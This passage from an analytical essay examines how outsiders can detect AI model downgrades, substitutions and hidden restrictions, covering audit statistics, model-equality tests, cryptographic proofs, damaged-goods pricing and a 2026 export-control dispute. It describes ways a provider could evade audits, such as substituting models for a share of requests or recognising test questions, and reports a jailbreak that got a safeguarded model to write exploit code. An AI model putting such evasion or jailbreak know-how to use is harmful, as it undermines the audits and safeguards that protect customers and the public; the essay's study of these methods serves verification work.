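The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% threshold and the 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 75%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 tasks per version.

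| Success rate falls from 80% to | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|
| 60% | 80 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 77% | 2,940 |
| 79% | 25,600 |

Many respected tests are far too small for this purpose. Agents' Last Exam has 152 public tasks. If a model passed 80% of a test that size, comparing one run of each version would reliably detect only drops of about 14 percentage points or more.

Giving both versions the same tasks makes a downgrade easier to detect, because some of the chance variation cancels out. If the two versions get different results on only 15% of the tasks, about 470 tasks are enough to detect a five-point fall in the pass rate. But the tester must have run the tasks on the old version before the company replaced it, and few customers keep such results.

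Testing repeatedly also produces false alarms. A customer who checks an unchanged model every week at the 5% significance threshold has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. When millions of people use a model, some will sincerely report a decline that never happened. Complaints on social media are therefore weak evidence of a downgrade, but a company doesn't refute them by finding nothing in its usual tests.

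### Declines in GPT-4 and Claude

In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June versions. On the question of whether each of 500 numbers was prime, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, a drop too large to be explained by sampling error.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon pointed out that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A test using only composite numbers would have shown an equally large improvement. Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and composites and still found that accuracy fell, from 84% to 51%. So the two groups disagreed about whether the March version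 had been any good at the task.

The study also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting, because the June version put extra marks around its code. This would have been a real problem for customers whose software ran the output directly, but it did not show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

Two years later, Anthropic confirmed in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that complaints about Claude had been justified, and attributed the problems to three overlapping bugs. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, where the answers were worse. From 5 August, this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

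The other two bugs disrupted how the model picked its next token. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, in software that prepares programs for Google's TPU chips, could exclude the most likely token. Whether it appeared depended on details as minor as whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools.

The misrouting shows how a small share of bad answers can be hard to detect in an average. Suppose it lowered the success rate from 80% to 60% on the requests it affected. If it affected 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points, and a tester would need almost a million requests per version to detect the drop. If it affected 16%, the overall rate would fall by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 requests per version would be enough.

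The harm was also uneven. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too, so some customers had persistently bad service while others noticed nothing. Customers who used Claude through Google's cloud were almost entirely unaffected.

Anthropic did not catch the bugs with its own tests, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, and nothing in its account contradicts that. But even with full access to the system, the company took weeks to explain a real decline in its own product.

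A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks" and that some users cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change to Claude Code | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Faster but somewhat less capable answers |
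| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour; a bug then repeated this at every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive work |
| New instruction to keep text short | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

None of these changes affected the API, so someone who checked the complaints by testing Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that the users were mistaken. An audit has to cover the product people are complaining about, including its harness and default settings.

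Anthropic had tested the instruction about length for several weeks without seeing any harm. It found the 3% drop only after running a broader set of evaluations. If the drop was three percentage points from a starting rate of 80%, an outsider would need nearly 3,000 tasks per version to detect it reliably, and the instruction was in place for only four days.

The changes also differed in how openly Anthropic made them. It told users about the lower effort setting in the product, and they could raise it again, though most did not. The deletion bug was an accident. Anthropic said in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models, less than two months before it released Fable 5 with the hidden limit.

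### Testing which model a service is running

Comparing the wording of answers can reveal a change much sooner than comparing success rates. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses this comparison to check whether a service is running the model it claims to run. The method needs no answer key, so customers can apply it to their own kind of work.

In their main experiments, they took 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and had a model continue each one about ten times, for up to 50 tokens. They collected one set of continuations from the original model and another from the version under test. They then compared pairs of continuations of the same passage and counted the positions at which both had the same token. If the two versions are the same, a pair with one continuation from each set should match about as well as a pair from a single set. The test measures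 the difference:

distance = matches within the original's set + matches within the service's set − 2 × matches between the sets.

Each term is an average over pairs. If pairs within each set match at 6 positions and pairs across the sets match at 5, the distance is 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. Gao and colleagues then drew both sets from the original model 1,000 times to see how large a distance chance alone would produce.

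The researchers tested the method on models they had altered on purpose. Some were quantized, which made their weights less precise and the models cheaper to run. Others had a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes the output recognisable later. With about ten continuations per passage, the test detected a median of 77.4% of these cases. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantization, to 16-bit numbers. It usually detected when a different model had replaced the original, though it missed about a quarter of swaps between similar Llama models.

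The test could also detect light finetuning. When Gao and colleagues briefly trained a Llama model on computer code, the test detected a change in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time. This suggests that finetuning a model in one field may detectably change its output in others. However, if an operator applied the extra weights from finetuning only to flagged requests, responses to all other requests would be unchanged.

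Gao and colleagues then tested services that sold access to four Llama models in summer 2024, spending less than $1 on each audit. Of 31 combinations of provider and model, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. If every provider had been serving the original, the 5% threshold would have produced one or two false alarms. Some of the services were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

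The test can detect a change in wording, but a watermark, a wrong setting or even an improvement could also trigger it. A customer still needs a benchmark to find out whether the service has become worse.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It compares three of them with the official versions on mathematics, science and safety questions. One service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's on the mathematics and science questions, a result consistent with evidence from a separate fingerprinting method. According to the study, passing the test does not prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the questions the auditor sampled.

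A dishonest provider could substitute a cheaper model only some of the time, or recognise test questions and send them to the advertised model. Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based on text alone are weak against these tactics. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens works better, but many services do not reveal them.

Partial substitution is harder to detect than a complete swap under Gao and colleagues' measure. If a provider sends a random share q of requests to another model, the distance is q² times what it would be after a complete swap. Replacing 10% of the answers therefore produces 1% of the distance, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many samples to detect the substitution.

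Closed models pose a more basic problem because the auditor has no original weights to compare with. The auditor can save the service's answers and compare them with later ones, which would reveal many changes. But this would not have revealed Fable 5's hidden limit, which was in place from the first day of public access, so any saved answers about pretraining pipelines would already have been weakened. The later switch to Opus 4.8 would have shown up as a change, but by then Anthropic had announced it.

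### Proving which model answered

An auditor could ask the developer to prove which model it is running instead of inferring this from the model's answers. The developer would first publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights, like the ones Anthropic published for its unreleased reports of software flaws. It would then have to show that those weights produced a given answer. Researchers have developed three ways of doing this.

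A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs, here the model's weights. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the developer or its hardware, but producing it is slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) cut the time for GPT-2 to under 25 seconds, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. At these speeds, a developer could prove an occasional disputed answer from a modest model, but not every answer from a frontier model.

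Secure hardware adds much less computational overhead. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement about the software running inside it. If that software checks the model's weights, the customer can compare the signed statement with the published commitment. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) measured a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100 processors. However, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that the developer, who has physical access to the machines, cannot break the protection.

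The remaining option is to have a trusted checker recompute a random sample of answers. This is hard because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware. Results can even be inconsistent within a single system. In December 2024, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token on TPU chips, a bug it traced to parts of the calculation running at different levels of precision. A checker therefore has to allow some variation, but not enough to hide cheating.

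*TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) has the provider store a 258-byte record of the model's internal activity for every 32 tokens. A checker then repeats the calculation to see whether the record matches. In *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025), the provider and checker instead use the same random seed, so they should get nearly the same tokens if the provider is running the model it claims to run. *DiFR* could identify a model quantized to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output.

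| Method | Measured cost | Whom or what the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Up to 15 minutes for one inference at 13 billion parameters | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Secure hardware | 4% to 8% of throughput on H100 processors | The chip's manufacturer and its physical security |
| Recomputing a sample | 258 bytes per 32 tokens with TOPLOC, plus the repeated calculation | A checker who has the weights |

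Recomputation would also help detect rare interventions. If a provider tampers with 1% of answers, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer. At 0.03%, this again takes about 10,000 checks. Unlike a customer sending random requests, the checker could recognise an altered answer, because the published model would not have produced it. This many checks would be feasible for a large service, since 10,000 is only 0.1% of ten million requests.

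All three methods depend on what the developer has committed to. A commitment to the main weights alone would not necessarily expose an added instruction, because the committed model would still have produced the answer, only from a different prompt. The proof would have to cover the user's exact text, the system prompt, and any steering vectors or additional weights. Even then, if the developer had built a hidden limit into the committed system from the start, the proof would succeed with the limit in effect. Forethought suggests that companies publish a "system spec" describing how the whole deployed system behaves. An auditor who was allowed to inspect the committed system could then check it against the spec.

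Such a commitment would have helped in the disputes over o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, because it could have shown immediately that the announced and released models differed. But it would reveal nothing about models the company had not committed to. Anthropic could prove that every Fable 5 customer had received the weights that outside testers had examined, even if its own staff were using Model 2.

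## Commercial and political reasons for limited versions

Developers usually cite safety when they restrict a model, but companies in other industries sell deliberately weakened products because doing so earns them more money.

### Damaged goods

In 1990, IBM introduced a cheaper version of its laser printer that ran 50% slower. PC Magazine discovered that the two printers were identical except for a few chips IBM had added to slow the cheaper one down, according to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017). Economists call such a product a damaged good. Deneckere and McAfee showed in *Damaged Goods* (1996) that a seller who makes part of its output worse to charge different customers different prices can sometimes leave everyone better off.

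Suppose a developer has trained a model and can serve it at no cost. A security firm would pay up to 100 for the full model and 50 for a version that refuses to write exploits. An accountant, who has little use for exploits, would pay up to 40 for the full model and 35 for the reduced one. If the developer sells only the full model at one price, it earns the most by charging 100 and selling to the security firm alone. Charging 40 would bring in both customers but earn only 80.

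Now the developer adds the reduced version at 35, and the accountant buys it. The security firm values the reduced version at 50, so buying it would give the firm a surplus of 50 − 35 = 15. The developer can therefore charge the firm at most 100 − 15 = 85 for the full model. The developer earns 35 + 85 = 120. The security firm pays 15 less than before, and the accountant is no worse off.

The result changes if there are three accountants. The best single price is then 40, which all four customers pay, earning 160 in total. Selling two versions earns 3 × 35 + 85 = 190. The accountants pay 5 less for something worth 5 less to them, but the security firm pays 85 for a model it would get for 40 at the single price.

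| Customers | Earnings at one price | Earnings with two versions | Developer | Security firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One security firm, one accountant | 100 | 120 | Gains 20 | Gains 15 |
| One security firm, three accountants | 160 | 190 | Gains 30 | Loses 45 |

Damaging a product does not always pay. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out when it does. Let v be the value of the full version to a customer, λ(v) the value of the reduced version to the same customer, and c the cost of serving either one. Selling both is profitable if

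(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, around the price the seller would charge for the full version alone. In the example, c is zero, and the ratio is 0.875 for the accountant and 0.5 for the security firm. If the reduced version were worth half as much as the full one to everybody, the ratio would be the same for both. With one customer of each kind, the developer could then charge 20 for the reduced version and 70 for the full one. That makes 90, less than the 100 it could earn from the full version alone.

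A company therefore profits most when the limited version lacks what the biggest spenders need but still serves everyone else. Blocking exploit writing does this quite well. Anthropic may have designed Fable 5's classifiers purely to prevent misuse, but a company that cared only about revenue might have chosen similar ones, so the design is weak evidence of the motive.

In one of McAfee's examples, Sharp sold a DVD player that could play European discs but hid the necessary button under the plastic cover of the remote control. Enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover to reach it. People who think a restricted model is the full model under a thin layer of restrictions expect jailbreaks to give access to the full model in much the same way.

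McAfee also checked whether FedEx deliberately delays its cheaper packages. He sent next-day and second-day packages to four addresses at the same time. FedEx held three of the four second-day packages in Los Angeles for a day and then shipped them overnight. He could detect the delay because he could buy both services and read the tracking records. A customer waiting for an AI model has no such records and can't buy the internal version for comparison.

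### Prices of restricted models

Anthropic apparently charged the same for Fable 5.1 as for the less restricted Mythos 5.1, whereas a seller of damaged goods charges more for the full version. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), Anthropic's pricing page listed both models at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Anthropic also turned away customers who would have paid. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Ordinary price discrimination explains the split between Fable and Mythos poorly, because it would mean selling the full version to anyone who could afford it. Still, large partners may not pay list prices, and Anthropic could profit indirectly if a firm that gets Mythos moves its other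 work to Claude.

Competition makes a purely commercial restriction hard to sustain. McAfee notes that if both versions cost the same to produce, a competitive market would offer only the full one, because a rival could sell it at the lower price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40, the same as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.2 Astra. Two companies that compete this closely would struggle to keep a valuable ability from paying customers unless both held it back. Both do hold back cybersecurity abilities, and a shared fear of misuse or of government action explains this better than pricing does.

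Smaller models such as GPT-6.2 Sol are usually not damaged goods in this sense. They cost less to run, so companies would offer them alongside the larger ones even in a competitive market.

### What a company can prove about a hidden model

A developer can prove that it has a strong model by using it to do something no public model has done, but this doesn't prove that it has nothing stronger. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are evidence that the company had a model capable of producing them, but they don't rule out a better one. Outsiders would need access to a company's records and computers to put an upper limit on the strength of its models.

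It is easier to catch a company exaggerating what its models can do than concealing it. Doubters can ask for a demonstration, and a company that keeps refusing will lose credibility. But a demonstration doesn't help someone who suspects that a company has a more capable model than it admits. The public learned of Mythos Preview in March because of a leak.

Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate what a hidden model can do. Overstating brings prestige and can attract investors and talented staff. Understating can keep regulators away and avoid alerting rivals to what is possible. The more useful claim depends on the audience, and one document can address two audiences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after a dispute with the US government, claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws "more effectively than any other model" and that Fable 5,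 which has the same weights, provides "no such unique offensive capabilities".

Both claims can be true if Fable 5's safeguards hold. But the first would appeal to security firms choosing a tool, and the second to officials worried about what the public could do.

Exaggeration can also backfire, because regulators read the same announcements as investors. In June, days after the US government restricted both models, Fortune (2026) described the dispute as a risk to Anthropic's planned share offering.

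### The charge that danger sells

Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when it withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) called the decision unusual for a company valued at about $380 billion, but said it could pay off in the long run.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus soon argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He felt that Anthropic had "to a certain degree" played the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, written after the company released Fable 5 in June, he described its routine as "scare, hype, release". He noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all later moved to Anthropic, had helped write OpenAI's 2019 post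 on withholding GPT-2.

*Against credulous AI hype* suggests that Anthropic may have published its claims about Mythos Preview without releasing the model because it was not ready. The essay disputes podcast host Rob Wiblin's view that withholding the model was very costly for Anthropic. Wiblin thought a release would probably raise the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay considers this estimate unexplained and close to marketing.

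The computer scientist Cal Newport argued more broadly in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone can verify them independently. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the alarm as "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX. Self-delusion is a different accusation from lying to raise a share price.

Some of this scepticism was reasonable in April. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that security experts agreed the model's abilities mattered, though not all believed the most alarming claims. Later evidence suggests that the announcement had substance. Mozilla fixed flaws in Firefox that the model had found, and the model completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. The model was clearly ready for some customers, even if Anthropic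 could not yet have served it to millions.

The timing looks suspicious, at least at first.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public |
| Late May | Anthropic closes a $65 billion funding round at a reported valuation of $965 billion |
| 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially for a share offering |
| 8 June | OpenAI files confidentially for a share offering |
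| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

Anthropic's valuation rose by a factor of about 2.5 between April and late May, and Marcus linked the rise to the Mythos announcement. But Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that revenue also grew by a factor of about 2.5 (145%) from the first quarter to the second. Publicity may have helped both, but the revenue growth gave investors a good reason to pay more even if they ignored Mythos.

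The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026) reports that, while preparing to go public, both companies called for ways to slow AI development and also released stronger models. The article acknowledges that they may sincerely want rules that bind their competitors too, but it also suggests that the warnings are an easy way to protect their reputations. Neither company responded to The Next Web's request for comment.

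Dianne Na Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 in June because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind. The company says that in the month before the release it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem. That expense makes it less likely that the earlier restriction was a publicity stunt.

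Withholding a model costs much more than issuing a warning. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old. The public waited at least 75 days for a Mythos-class model, which is about 40% of six months. Anthropic therefore gave up part of the period in which a new model earns the most, although it lost less than 40% of its revenue because it had other models to sell.

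Anthropic's next move shows commercial pressure more clearly. On 1 September, it loosened some safeguards after customers complained about refusals. In *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, Axios reports Anthropic's estimate that its classifiers would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. The old classifiers blocked a lot of harmless work, so there may have been good reason to loosen them. But if customers were attracted by exaggerated danger, Anthropic would have had less reason to make its restrictions less noticeable just before it sold shares.

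### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had an obvious opportunity to exaggerate its power in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, but the risk warnings there are weak evidence that it did. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335-page document covers risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public.

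In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as a routine problem. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Critics had accused Anthropic in April of using fear as marketing. If he is right that it was playing down the danger by October, hype alone does not explain its behavior in both months.

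Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted by Yeni Şafak. It regularly judges whether a model is safe to release, but according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it acknowledged that it might misidentify which capabilities to restrict. Buyers of the public version therefore have no guarantee that Anthropic has restricted every capability it should and no others.

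Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That day, Amodei, the company's CEO, promised that it would take as long as necessary to make its models safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

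Outside shareholders have limited power to make him break that promise. Under the structure in the prospectus, a company controlled by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But a falling share price could still put pressure on the founders, because it would make it harder to raise money for computing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

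By the autumn, OpenAI was no longer about to go public. Yeni Şafak reports that it planned to wait until 2027. OpenAI still needed private investors, so it still had an incentive to exaggerate, but the delay weakens the argument that its October and November claims about hidden models were meant to promote a stock market debut.

### Limits against copying

A developer may also limit a model to stop competitors from training their own models on its answers (distillation). Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Anthropic sends suspected distillation requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. The competitor then trains on answers from a weaker model. In the experiments with password-locked models, this was often a handicap.

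Developers can also withhold a model's full reasoning while still providing its answers. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. This left users with less to check the answers against and rivals with less to train on.

These limits can affect honest customers too. Someone might collect thousands of answers to train a small in-house model, or to compare Fable 5 with its competitors. To the developer, a large benchmark run from one account could look like an attempt to copy the model. If a classifier misclassified the benchmark as copying, it would lower the tested model's score.

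A developer can best protect a model by not releasing it. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that expects rivals to catch up this quickly might earn more by using its best model to build the next one than by selling it. This motive would create a real gap between internal and public models even if the internal model posed no danger, and it would give the company a reason to say little about the internal model.

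### Limits from scarce computing

A shortage of chips can limit public access to a model even when its developer would like to sell more. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance. A cap like this limits how much customers can use the model without making its answers worse. Anthropic planned to charge separately for Fable 5 after 7 July, but extended subscribers' access until 12 July after complaints.

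A developer can also save computing power on each answer by having the model reason for less time, as Google openly did with Deep Think.

A chip shortage should affect all customers, whatever they use the model for, and a high enough price would resolve it. A safety restriction depends on the subject and the customer, and paying more does not remove it. Fable 5's classifiers look like a safety restriction. Rerouting flagged requests to a smaller model may save Anthropic some money, but a company trying to cut costs would also reroute common requests, not just those about exploits and pathogens.

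Mythos Preview is harder to classify because Anthropic withheld it from the public for all uses, which a developer short of chips might also have done. The model may have been both too risky and too expensive to offer widely, in which case the company could honestly cite the risk without mentioning the expense.

### The export-control order of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government restricted both. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon was an unusual source for the report because it owns shares in Anthropic, supplies its computing and resells its models.

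At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

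Export controls usually apply to goods or technology leaving a country, but US law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes what it calls the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

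CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a product offered to hundreds of millions of people. If it did, Anthropic said, no frontier developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

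The company argued on technical grounds that the Amazon researchers had not unlocked anything special. It found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If those findings are right, the order kept foreigners from getting help that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, already offered.

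This is a good argument about the particular findings in the report, but it is less reassuring about the safeguards, because a method that gets Fable 5 to do one blocked task might work on harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine defensive work, which it blocks as a precaution even though such requests are probably harmless. That claim rests on the company's own tests, and it badly wanted to make its product available again. But the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

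Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore it for a set of US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress". The government could approve Mythos 5's few users by name, but it could not do this for Fable 5's users. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day.

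The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic has described these commitments and the changes it made.

| Subject | What Anthropic did or promised |
|---|---|
| The Amazon technique | Trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases |
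| Future models | Give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards |
| New jailbreaks | Investigate serious ones quickly and notify officials |
| Research | Provide staff and computing for joint work with the government |
| Industry rules | Help to develop a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing |

This settlement left customers with a weaker model, because the new classifier apparently caused the drop in Fable 5's score on Mercor's software engineering test. Political pressure measurably reduced a public model's performance without any change to its weights. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

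The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion measures the capability gap between the jailbroken model and the tools already available to attackers, so a jailbreak becomes less serious on this criterion as freely available models improve, even if the restricted model stays the same.

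### Governments and access

As well as restricting Anthropic's models, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this limited preview as government-mandated, which is stronger than a request. Either way, people who saw only the staged release could not have known from the product how much of the delay was OpenAI's choice.

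Governments don't always want tighter restrictions. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a version of its model without the guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Within a few months, the June order penalised Anthropic for the opposite reason, restricting its models too little. According to Fortune, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted after the order that events kept proving the label "was the right move".

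Foreign access to the strongest models now depends partly on the US government. Around the beginning of June, Anthropic offered European governments and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, restricted access to Mythos for testing, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Files Confidential S-1 as It Prepares for a Possible IPO*. The order of 12 June kept Europeans from using Mythos 5, though it did not cover Mythos Preview. Two weeks later, the government restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about its international partners.

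A European agency that wants to test the unrestricted version of a model sold to Europeans may therefore need the consent of both the US government and the developer. If either refuses, the agency can test only the public version and has to rely on American or British testers to test the unrestricted one.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies with foreign staff to find every tool that might call Fable 5 or Mythos 5, work out which foreign nationals could use each one, and prepare to block or reroute the requests. A company that followed this advice could have to run two versions of its own software, with the weaker one for foreign employees.

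Countries can also build their own frontier models or buy from less restrictive suppliers, though this is slower. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that the order gave them a strong incentive to do so. There are signs of a shift toward open models, but the cause is unclear. At Vercel, a platform for software developers, the share of text traffic going to open models rose from 13% in April to over half in August, according to Yeni Şafak. Low prices could explain much of this increase, and Vercel's customers still spent nearly two thirds of their money on Anthropic's models.

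The chips that Nvidia made for China are a useful comparison because their weaknesses followed from a published rule. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of chips that exceeded set limits on both computing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600. After the government tightened the rule in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20. It had about 15% of the H100's peak speed at a common kind of AI arithmetic, but more memory, so it remained useful for running trained models. Buyers knew the chip's limits in advance and could test it when it arrived, and some could decline to buy it. In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Fable 5's customers had no comparable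 specification. The new classifier lowered the model's score on Mercor's test by about 11 points, and customers learned the size of the drop only because Mercor had tested the model before the change.

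## Who can check a developer's claim

Mercor could compare two versions of Fable 5 because Anthropic had offered both to customers. Anthropic never sold Model 2, so outsiders need the company's cooperation to check claims about that model.

### What a checker needs

To confirm the size of a gap, a checker has to run both versions on the same tasks and with the same effort, as agreed in advance. It also needs a record of every fallback and refusal, test questions the developer has not seen, and the freedom to publish whatever it finds.

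Two versions may not be enough. An internal model can have better weights than the public one and also lack its safeguards. A third run, of the public model with its safeguards lifted, separates the two effects:

S_internal − S_public = (S_internal − S_unblocked) + (S_unblocked − S_public).

Suppose the internal model solves 62% of the tasks, and the public model solves 50% with its safeguards and 54% without them. Of the 12-point gap, 8 points come from the difference between the models and 4 from the safeguards. A jailbreak could recover only the 4 points lost to the safeguards.

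The checker also needs enough tasks. Say there are 500, of which the internal model alone solves 90 and the public version alone solves 30. The gap is then 60/500, or 12 points, and its standard error is

√(90 + 30 − 60²/500) / 500 ≈ 2.1 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 16 points, which is good evidence of a gap, though the upper estimate is twice the lower. With the 152 public tasks of Agents' Last Exam, the interval would be almost twice as wide.

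If the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights before it sees the questions, it cannot train the tested models on those questions. But it can still keep them and train later models on them, so the checker may be able to use each set only once.

### Tests by government institutes

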